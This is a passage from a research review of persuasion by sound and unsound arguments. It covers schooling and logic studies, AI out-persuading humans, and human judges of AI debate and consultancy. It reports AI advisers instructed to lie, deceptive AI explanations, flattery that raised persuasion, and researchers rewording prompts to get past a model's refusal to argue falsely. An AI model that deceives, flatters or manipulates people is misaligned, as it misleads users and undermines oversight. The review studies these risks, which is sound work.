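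People with a little schooling reacted very differently. The most educated group were women at a teachers' school who had studied for two or three years. Luria reports that educated participants drew the right conclusion immediately, whether or not the premises were true. A year of school seems to raise IQ only slightly, so such a short education probably did not greatly improve their general ability to reason. They may instead have learned that in school exercises the pupil accepts whatever the teacher says for the sake of the problem and answers from that alone.

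Luria's account does not establish that schooling caused the change. It doesn't report how many people gave each kind of answer, and he had expected to find the difference. Those with some schooling also led different lives, since many helped to run collective farms. Villagers may also have had good reasons not to commit themselves in front of strangers during collectivisation.

### Refusing a premise and failing to reason

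Cole and Scribner's *Culture and Thought* (1974) reports a similar pattern among the Kpelle people of Liberia. In one study, Kpelle villagers got 33% of the logic problems right, mostly for the wrong reason. In a follow-up, high school students got 90% right. Children aged 10 to 14 who had never been to school answered like the village adults, while those who had reached third grade answered more like the high school students. Age can't explain the difference between the children, but families that sent their children to school may have differed in other ways.

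Some people seem to have answered wrongly because they missed or forgot part of the problem, rather than because they distrusted it. Scribner asked people to repeat each problem after solving it, then reread it slowly and asked them to repeat it again. One problem said that a chief's brother gave him either a goat or a chicken, and did not give him a goat, then asked whether he gave him a chicken. One participant answered yes, because "I know he gave it to him", and left out the statement about not giving a goat both times they repeated the problem. Nobody could work out the answer without that statement. In McGuire's terms, this participant had not taken in the argument, whereas Luria's villager probably had but did not accept it.

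When the problem was told as a folk tale, Kpelle participants did much better. In a study by John Gay, two suitors threaten to kill a girl's father unless he accepts a gift from one of them. One suitor says the father must take money *and* sickness, the other that he must take money *or* sickness. The second offer is better, because the father can take the money alone. Gay tested several versions of the story on two groups of nonliterate Kpelle adults, a group of Kpelle high school students and 36 American college students. All four groups gave the same percentage of wrong answers.

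The Americans gave more right answers, because about a fifth of the Kpelle answers were irrelevant. Nearly all of these came when both gifts were bad, and some people said they would rather die than accept either suitor. Kpelle high school students gave irrelevant answers as often as the nonliterate adults did, so lack of schooling doesn't explain them.

Cole and Scribner conclude that there is no evidence of a "primitive" logic. Kpelle participants made much the same kinds of mistakes as American students, but often would not stay within the problem the experimenter had set. This matters for persuasion because someone who can reason but won't grant a premise will be as unmoved by the argument as someone who can't follow it. An experimenter who recorded only their opinions could not tell the two apart.

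### When one person has the right answer

Experiments on group discussion also suggest that sound arguments persuade people. On many problems with a provably correct answer, a group will adopt that answer if just one member understands it. Psychologists call this "truth wins".

The usual example is a card problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites three studies of this task. The success rate was 9% alone and 70% in groups in the first study,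 9% and 50% in the second, and 20% and 63% in the third.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether groups simply follow their most confident member, who is often right. They gave 42 students in Paris the three trick problems from Frederick's test, then showed them a printed argument that another participant had made, without that person present. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one did not switch in any of 35 cases.

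That comparison overstates how persuasive the sound arguments are, because the students who read the unsound ones had already solved the problem. Two later versions of the experiment, with online participants, are more informative. They used this puzzle: Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

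Participants read this argument and one for the popular wrong answer. Of the 50 who had started with the wrong answer, 21 (42%) changed their minds. Another group had to say whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. Here "impossible to tell" is the correct answer, because it depends on whether Linda is married. After reading the same two arguments, only one of the 26 who had answered correctly switched (4%). Both groups had started with the same answer, but the argument for "yes" was sound only for the first question. The gap of 38 percentage points is therefore a fairly direct measure of discrimination, although the samples were small.

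The sound argument still failed to persuade more than half of the people who had not solved the original puzzle on their own. Only five had solved it, so 26 out of 55 had the right answer after reading both arguments. If an AI debate had ended there, slightly more judges would have reached the wrong verdict than the right one.

Trouche and his co-authors also found that confident people were not harder to convince. In a larger version of the experiment, 166 people began with the popular wrong answer and read the argument for the right one. The argument changed the minds of 42% of the more confident half and 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sixty-two of the 65 people who switched could then justify the new answer, as the understanding/acceptance principle predicts.

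Face-to-face discussion worked better than a printed argument. The team had Swiss university students discuss the Linda puzzle in groups, and French fifth graders, aged about 11, discuss three arithmetic problems:

| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups adopting the right answer when a member already had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda puzzle (university students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
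| Birds (fifth graders) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Bookshelf (fifth graders) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamps (fifth graders) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

The bookshelf problem shows how a child can win such an argument. Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right, so how many books does she have? Most children who get it wrong add the numbers and answer 77, which counts the favourite book twice. A child who sees this can point it out, and the others can check it on a short row of books. In the bird and bookshelf problems, the group adopted the right answer in 11 of the 12 cases where someone had it but was not the single most confident member.

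Confidence mattered more in the stamp problem. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many people answer €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for seems to cancel his first profit. The right calculation is easy to check, yet five of the 13 groups in which a child had done it settled on a wrong answer. Trouche and his co-authors suggest that the children who were right could not explain why the other calculation was wrong. A listener who sees no mistake in either argument has to choose some other way, and in these groups the most confident child often prevailed. For a debate judge, then, a proof that is easy to check may not be enough unless the mistake on the other side is also easy to see.

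In other experiments, too, the right answer did not always prevail. Trouche and his co-authors describe one in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs adopted that partner's answer. In some such experiments, the person with the right answer may have guessed it and so had no good argument to offer.

Massolo and colleagues found that discussion helped 239 Argentine undergraduates to recognise valid arguments but not to reject invalid ones. Students discussing in groups judged 81% of valid arguments correctly, compared with 68% for students working alone. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, groups were correct only about 50% of the time, compared with 61% for students working alone. Group members who all believe a conclusion have little reason to look for flaws in the argument for it. An AI debater rewarded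 for finding flaws might help, if the judge can recognise the flaws it points out.

### Evidence from Maya communities

All of these participants had been to school, and most of them to university. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, looked for the same effects among indigenous Maya in Guatemala. In two studies, people did better with group discussion than alone, as in Western samples. People reasoning alone tended to look for reasons to support their own answer, which stopped them from correcting it. But they judged other people's arguments more soundly, and arguments for the right answer convinced them more often than arguments for a wrong one.

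The study of Guatemalan Maya is the best evidence that telling good arguments from bad does not depend on growing up in a rich, highly schooled society. It does not show whether people with no schooling at all can do this, because some Guatemalan Maya have been to school and others have not. It also shows only that the participants could tell right arguments from wrong ones, and they may have done so less well than university students would.

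Very young children, who have had little or no schooling, provide some further evidence. *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement* (Castelain, Bernard and colleagues, 2015) found that Maya children aged four to six were more inclined to believe a claim backed by a strong argument than one backed by a weak one. Anthropologists' accounts suggest that adults in this population seldom reason with children, so the children had probably not learned this preference from being argued with at home.

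### Premises that listeners can check

These findings fit together if people with little schooling are persuaded by sound arguments when they can check each step, and less often when they have to take premises on trust. Suppose an argument depends on five independent claims and a listener is 80% sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the listener can check the claims and becomes 99% sure of each, the chance rises to 95%. A listener who is only 80% sure of each claim may therefore be reasoning well in staying unconvinced.

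Most real arguments contain both kinds of step. In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, any judge can see that a traveller without a passport can't fly to Bali. But a judge who doesn't know how long an expedited passport takes must look it up or accept a debater's answer. If this explanation is right, debate procedures that give judges steps they can check should especially help those with little schooling.

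Schooling still matters because it affects which steps of an argument a person can check. Trouche and his co-authors discuss a physics problem on which group discussion made children's answers worse. Solving it required distinguishing how fast something turns from how fast it travels. Two points on a spinning wheel turn at the same rate, but the outer one travels farther in the same time. Children who had never encountered this distinction could not check an argument that relied on it, and there were sensible arguments for the wrong answer.

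The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Luria, Cole and Scribner mostly asked people to solve problems and did not measure whether an argument changed their beliefs. The group experiments did measure this, but nearly all used puzzles with one provable answer, which also ask people to accept premises without evidence. Students usually accept them because they know how puzzles work, but one Swiss group did not. Although one member had solved the Linda puzzle, the group rejected the answer on the grounds that a widow, for example, may be neither "married" nor "not married". The researchers left this group out of the analysis because it had understood the logic. Luria's villagers also brought in outside knowledge, but he described them as avoiding the task.

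A better test would compare schooled and unschooled adults from the same community, using spoken arguments. Some arguments would rest on things the listeners could check on the spot, such as whether adding two positions in a row of stones counts one stone twice. Others would rest on claims about a distant place. Each argument would have a sound and an unsound version. If the ability to check is what matters, unschooled listeners should tell sound arguments about the stones from unsound ones about as well as schooled listeners do, and the gap should appear mainly on arguments about the distant place. If the gap is just as large for the stones, schooling must be improving people's judgement in some other way.

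## Who is moved by true and false arguments made by AI

An AI system can make factual claims much faster than a listener can check them, which seems to be a large part of why AI is now so persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, the AI persuaders shifted opinions by about 13 points. Human persuaders did worse, although the more skilled ones were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Brackets give 95% intervals:

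| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

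Five to ten months later, most of the change had worn off. The AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of the type of AI behind chatbots, with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, but results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models covered are now old. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those messages were under 200 words, so the AI couldn't gain much from its speed.

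In the newer experiments, the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

The restricted systems made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit is close, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own; their restriction also changed length, pace and content.

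Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People seem to be very poor at telling whether an individual claim is accurate. They may still believe true conclusions more readily than false ones, because a persuader can use a false statistic to defend a reasonable policy.

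There are several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as the least knowledgeable students in Wood, Kallgren and Preisler's experiment seemed to do with the length of a message. If that is the main reason, AI should be especially persuasive to people who dislike effortful thinking. However, opinions formed with little thought usually fade quickly, and the AI systems' effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. About 14% of the AI effect remained, compared with 5% of the human effect, though both figures are imprecise.

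### Knowledge, education and labels

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant traits changed AI's lead over human persuaders. Only participants' starting opinion and knowledge of the issue clearly did. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

AI's lead over human persuaders is the difference between two effects, so a smaller lead among more knowledgeable people doesn't show that knowledge protects them from AI. Suppose AI moved both groups by 13 points, while human persuaders moved the less knowledgeable group by 6 and the more knowledgeable group by 7.6. AI's leads would be 7 and 5.4 points, as in the experiment, even though knowledge offered no protection from AI.

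Telling people that an AI wrote an argument may not make it less persuasive, even to the better educated. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers randomly told some that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages changed opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The paper reports the same pattern across levels of education and prior knowledge of the policy.

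The finding makes it unlikely that graduates simply ignore arguments from AI, but the study could easily have missed a smaller difference between graduates and non-graduates. If a third of the participants saw each version, about 1,070 people saw one of the two labels. On the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes, the label's effect would have to differ between the two groups by almost 9 points for a study of that size to detect it reliably, which is nearly as large as the whole effect of the messages.

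### Conversations about questions with right answers

Policy positions rarely have an agreed right answer, so these experiments can't show whether an audience can tell true conclusions from false ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 two-option questions that have right answers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* One asks which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates forward. It moves forward, because the heavier air piles up at the back. Another asks when a jar of sourdough starter was half full, if the starter doubles every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9. The researchers chose questions that people find hard. In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

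Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% (completely unsure) to 100%. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. The adviser was usually an AI system told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and allowed to lie. This is close to consultancy, the method AI debate is usually compared with, although participants were only warned that the adviser "may not always be correct".

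The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. For some participants it argued for the right answer every time, and for others it argued for the wrong answer every time. (The first two experiments also had a group for whom it was right half the time.) In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. The last two columns of this table show how many people adopted its answer in that conversation:

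| Experiment | Saw the right answer after each conversation | Average starting confidence | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 21% | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 23% | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 95% | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 95% | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only if the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Nobody can give judges this feedback on the questions AI debate is meant for, because nobody knows the answers yet.

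In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant was very unsure. The researchers estimated that someone that unsure had about a 40% chance, on average, of changing their answer anyway. The adviser had a harder task in the third experiment, where it argued against a correct answer that the participant was about 95% sure of. It still persuaded 38–48% of the people who had received no feedback.

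Participants' opinions of the adviser did not reliably guide their answers. In the first experiment, those whose adviser had always been wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the fifth conversation. Wood and her colleagues had found something similar among their least knowledgeable students, who could see that one message was weaker but resisted it no more than the stronger one.

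In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online talked to an adviser that was either an AI system or another participant. People agreed with the AI adviser after 83% of conversations and with the human adviser after 65%. This is partly because the AI adviser could explain a right answer, while human advisers often did not know why the right answer they had been assigned was right. When assigned the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity".

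### When true arguments have an advantage

The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. It uses the number of people who adopt each answer, instead of their average change in belief, to measure how well an audience tells true answers from false ones.

The separate experiments gave mixed results. In the fifth conversations of the first two, where people were unsure, AI advisers did not succeed detectably more often with true answers than with false ones. In the fourth, where people were confident, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. AI advisers succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

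Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. It succeeded in 81% of the conversations in which it argued for the truth and 71% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. The size of the gap depended on how confident the participant had been. Their statistical model gives these success rates:

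| Participant's starting confidence | AI argues for the truth (participant starts wrong) | AI argues for a falsehood (participant starts right) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Greater confidence lowered the adviser's success by 22 points among people who were right, but by only 6 among people who were wrong. Stubbornness alone would have lowered it by about as much in both groups. Confident people who are right probably tend to know a good reason for their answer, which the adviser can't easily explain away.

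This difference affects how many final verdicts are correct. Suppose half of the judges at each confidence level start out right and the adviser disagrees with every judge. Among judges who were 50% confident, 83% of those who started wrong and 18% of those who started right end up right, so about 50% of final verdicts are correct. Among judges who were 90% confident, the figures are 77% and 40%, so about 58% are correct.

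However, choosing confident judges is not an easy way to get this benefit, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Judges are also unlikely to be confident about the questions on which people most need help from AI, and the truth advantage was close to zero when participants had little confidence.

This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. The overall truth advantage is also somewhat uncertain, because the AI advisers occasionally gave up when they had to argue for a falsehood. Without those conversations, the advantage falls just short of significance (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence becomes stronger. The advisers may also have argued better for answers they would have given anyway. Those were normally the true answers, so an AI system whose own answers were mistaken might show no truth advantage, or an advantage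 for falsehoods.

The advantage seems to come from the exchange of arguments rather than from the true answers looking more plausible. In the third experiment, some participants received a message that named an answer as correct but gave no argument. In the first four rounds without feedback, these messages persuaded 25% of people when they were true and 32% when they were false. Conversations persuaded 81% when the adviser argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one, though the adviser's track record may account for some of the gap in these rounds.

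For some questions, the true answer was still harder to defend than the false one. One such question was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals exactly 1. It does, but the AI advisers more easily persuaded people that it doesn't. McGuire's two-step model predicts this kind of reversal when the sound argument is difficult and the unsound one is easy.

### Enjoying thought and knowing the subject

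In the first three experiments, participants also completed a questionnaire on traits connected with being easy to persuade. Three of its statements, including one about preferring easy tasks to mentally demanding ones, measured need for cognition, and agreeing with them lowered the score. The adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher that a participant scored on need for cognition. The reported p-value of 0.005 implies a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points.

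This result is tentative because need for cognition was one of ten traits on the questionnaire, and after correction for multiple tests the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). A similar result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). Both fit the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who enjoy thinking examine arguments more closely. Participants who disliked thinking may not have made the effort to counter a fluent adviser's arguments.

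People with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade on average, after allowing for whether the adviser was right, but the analysis does not show that they mainly resisted falsehoods. Overall, the adviser succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. If one more standard deviation of need for cognition lowered both rates by 3.9 points, to 77.1% and 67.1%, judges would reject more true answers as well as more false ones, and the gap between the two rates would still be 10 points.

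Expertise in the subject did not predict resistance to the adviser's persuasion. Participants rated how much formal or private study they had done in physics, logic and probability, on a five-point scale from none to a college major or professional training. Those with more study were more accurate and more confident at the start, so the ratings had some meaning. But the adviser persuaded them about as often as it persuaded everyone else (p = 0.40 across the three subjects), and on probability questions they were slightly easier to persuade.

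This seems to conflict with Wood, Kallgren and Preisler's experiment, in which knowledge mainly helped students to resist a weak message, but the two measures are quite different. Wood's team counted what students could recall about the exact issue. A student who has taken a physics course may never have thought about balloons in cars, and only 3% of the ratings in the newer experiments were at the top of the scale. The result is therefore better evidence about a general background in a field than about real knowledge of the question. It also isn't evidence about people without higher education, since everyone in the first three experiments was an undergraduate at the same American university.

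Social cues may also have mattered. When the AI adviser flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. The analysis adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, but the flattery wasn't randomized, so it may not have caused the difference.

### False explanations and cognitive reflection

Pennycook and Rand found that reflective people are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones. An AI system can make that harder by giving deceptive explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024) had 1,192 people make 20 judgements each about news headlines that an AI system had classified as true or false. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true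 ones more than wrong classifications without explanations did.

The paper concludes that cognitive reflection and trust in AI "do not necessarily protect individuals" from these effects. Reflective people could still be fooled less often than others. Suppose they believe 30% of false headlines, less reflective people believe 50%, and a deceptive explanation adds 20 points to both. The explanation would move both groups equally, but reflective people would believe 50% of the false headlines and less reflective people 70%. The paper's wording is compatible with this, and also with reflection giving some protection that is too weak to rely on.

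Bad logic did weaken the deceptive explanations. Participants found an explanation less credible when it had no real bearing on whether the headline was true. In an invented example, an AI system says that a headline about a city banning cars is true because the mayor is unpopular. Readers don't need to know anything about the city to see that this is no evidence of a ban. If the system instead says that the city council published the ban last Tuesday, the logic is fine, but readers have to know or look up whether the premise is true.

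Danry and colleagues' participants apparently noticed when a reason did not support its conclusion, but had trouble with reasons that were relevant but false. This fits the evidence from people with little schooling, who seem to judge arguments well when they can check each step. Careful thought is enough to notice that a reason does not support its conclusion, but noticing that a reason is false also takes some knowledge of the facts, which may be why reflection did not reliably protect people from being misled.

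### Fitting the argument to the person

An AI system that knows how much schooling someone has could adapt its arguments to that person, most obviously by making difficult arguments easier. In the invented example of McGuire's model, the easy argument was far more persuasive than the difficult one with the low-ability group, but hardly any more persuasive with the high-ability group. An AI system that could put every argument plainly would therefore gain most with less able people. Where the true answer is harder to explain than the false one, plain wording would help the true answer more, because the false argument is already easy to follow.

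Experiments have not directly tested who is moved by true and false arguments made by AI. In short online debates run by Salvi and colleagues, an AI system with information about each opponent's background, such as age or education, changed people's minds more often than human debaters did. But the system might have beaten human debaters without that information, so measuring the information's effect requires a comparison with the same system arguing without it.

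Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) made such a comparison in *Annie, Are You Okay?*. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical shares as investments, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had picked in advance. For half of the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic background and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

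Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI system's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the system's communication style to the person's personality had no reliable effect. Participants felt more influenced by the tailored advice but did not rate it as more correct or more trustworthy.

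An exploratory analysis suggested that people who said they had less investment expertise were easier to sway. That differs from what Jones and colleagues found with physics, logic and probability, but neither result is conclusive. The researchers chose shares for which several rankings were defensible, so moving towards the AI system's ranking was not a mistake. The experiment shows that tailoring can increase influence, but not whether it makes people worse at telling good advice from bad.

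Tailoring arguments to the reader does not always make them more persuasive. According to Rahman and colleagues' review, political messages that AI systems wrote for a reader's demographic and political profile did no better than untargeted ones, and larger studies of conversations found that an AI system's training and instructions affected persuasion more than personal information did. The same review describes experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations tailored to each person reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for two months. Costello and others have since found that AI systems can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the technique can work for false claims too.

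The results may be mixed partly because an AI system can adapt to its listener during a conversation, even without a profile of them. About half of the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments asked the adviser for evidence or clarification, or tested its reasoning with questions. If someone asks what "accelerating" means, the system learns more about which explanation they need than it would from their level of schooling.

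## How human judges with different knowledge and beliefs decide AI debates

Someone who talks to a single AI adviser, a setup called consultancy, has to spot its false claims alone. AI debate adds an opponent with a reason to point them out. To test whether this helps, several teams since 2022 have compared how often human judges reach the right verdict after a debate, after consultancy, and before hearing any arguments.

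In consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer half of the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones scores 85%. Judges who score that highly already reject most false arguments, so adding an opponent can improve their accuracy only a little.

The experiments also differ in how they put judges at a disadvantage. Some judges have not read a text that the debaters have read, some lack facts, and some lack a skill they need to follow the argument. Lacking a skill is closest to the problem debate is supposed to solve, because future AI systems may reason in ways people can't follow even with all the evidence in front of them. It is also the hardest disadvantage to study with current methods.

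### Judges who had not read the story

The earliest experiments used questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story then chose between the answers. A second experiment added a round of counterarguments. No AI system took part in either experiment. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work, report that these short debates did not make judges more accurate. Short extracts from the story did help in the first experiment, so the judges could use evidence when they had it.

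Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with trained human debaters, who could quote the story to the judge. Judges' accuracy rose from close to 50% to 84% after human debates and 74% after human consultancy (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so adding an opponent did not improve it.

The AI debaters of the time debated poorly. They used less than half as many quotations as the human debaters, relative to length, and 35% of the material they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the humans. A judge gets little help from an opponent who does not answer false claims, and judges gave the AI debaters only 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

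Judges differed widely in accuracy. The two best got all 36 of the human debates they judged between them right, and every judge in the top half got at least 90% right. If the two halves judged equally many debates, the lower half averaged no more than 78%. Some of this is luck, since some judges will score highest by chance. But if every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, a pair chosen in advance would get all 36 right only about 0.2% of the time (0.84³⁶). Even though this pair was picked for its high score, some judges were probably better than others.

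By 2024 AI debaters had improved. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used GPT-4-generation models to debate the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% with no help. Carro and colleagues note that verdicts also improved when Khan's team made the debaters more persuasive, as expected if persuasive skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest one.

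These results show that debate can help a judge who lacks only access to the text. For example, if the question is why a captain turned her ship back, a debater might quote the line "the fuel would not last another day". Any competent reader can see which answer this supports, so the judge only needs someone to find the line.

### Judges who could not read the code

In 2024, a team at New York University tried to create a more realistic gap by having people with no programming experience judge debates about computer code. The judges could see all the evidence but did not know how to read it. Each judge got a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce.

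Suppose two debaters disagree about a Python program that adds up the whole numbers in "range(1, 5)". One says the answer is 15, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The other says it is 10, because Python stops before the second number in the brackets. The second debater is right, but the first answer looks more natural, and a judge who doesn't know Python can't tell which rule it follows, even after checking both sums. The judge could look up this one rule, but a longer program may depend on dozens of them, and someone who cannot program may not know which ones to look up.

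The team ran two small pilots. In each, five judges took part in two debates and two consultancies apiece, for a total of ten debates and ten consultancies. The judges had a search engine but visited fewer than one website per session on average. GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy programs in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about much harder ones in the second.

Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers stopped the project. They concluded that their dishonest consultants were not persuasive enough to imitate a highly capable AI system misleading a person. The models argued poorly for wrong answers on the easy programs, and both sides made too many mistakes on the hard ones.

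The researchers had tried several remedies. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying, so they removed every such hint. They also gave both sides the same instructions, because different ones led to visibly different styles that could have revealed to judges who was lying. For the second pilot, they gave the models a record of how each variable changes as the program runs, with a doctored version for the side defending the wrong output, but the models still made obvious mistakes.

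The team did not regard this as a negative result for debate, and that seems right. If a false argument doesn't mislead judges when nobody answers it, the experiment can't show whether an opponent would have corrected them. Ten debates would have been too few anyway. If debate gave 90% accuracy and consultancy 70%, an experiment would need about 60 sessions of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

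The pilots therefore leave open the most important question about human judges. The problem that ended them may be smaller now. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers arguing for a false answer persuaded people who disagreed with them in 71% of conversations. A new version of the code study could use such models, after checking that they mislead non-programmers in consultancy.

### Judges who disagreed about COVID-19

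Debate also has to work for judges who already hold opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

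GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. The judges could not consult the scientific articles behind the claims, but could question the AI systems over three rounds. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
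| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges by the same amount, about 7 points. The paper's summary gives gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

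When the consultant disagreed with a judge, the two groups responded as follows:

| Judges | Persuaded by a consultant who was right | Persuaded by a consultant who was wrong | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Sceptical | 72% | 39% | 33 points |

Sceptics were much better at resisting false arguments and only slightly worse at accepting true ones. General distrust can't easily explain this, because it should have made them resist true arguments just as strongly. But the difference may not be real, since each percentage comes from 40 to 76 sessions and each judge contributed several. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a judge's beliefs on accuracy differed between debate and consultancy, but the result was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.55, interval 0.87 to 2.74).

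Before either procedure, the sceptics also judged the specific claims nearly as accurately as the mainstream judges did, despite the sceptics' general views about the pandemic. The experiment is therefore better evidence about judges who distrust the scientific consensus than about judges who know less.

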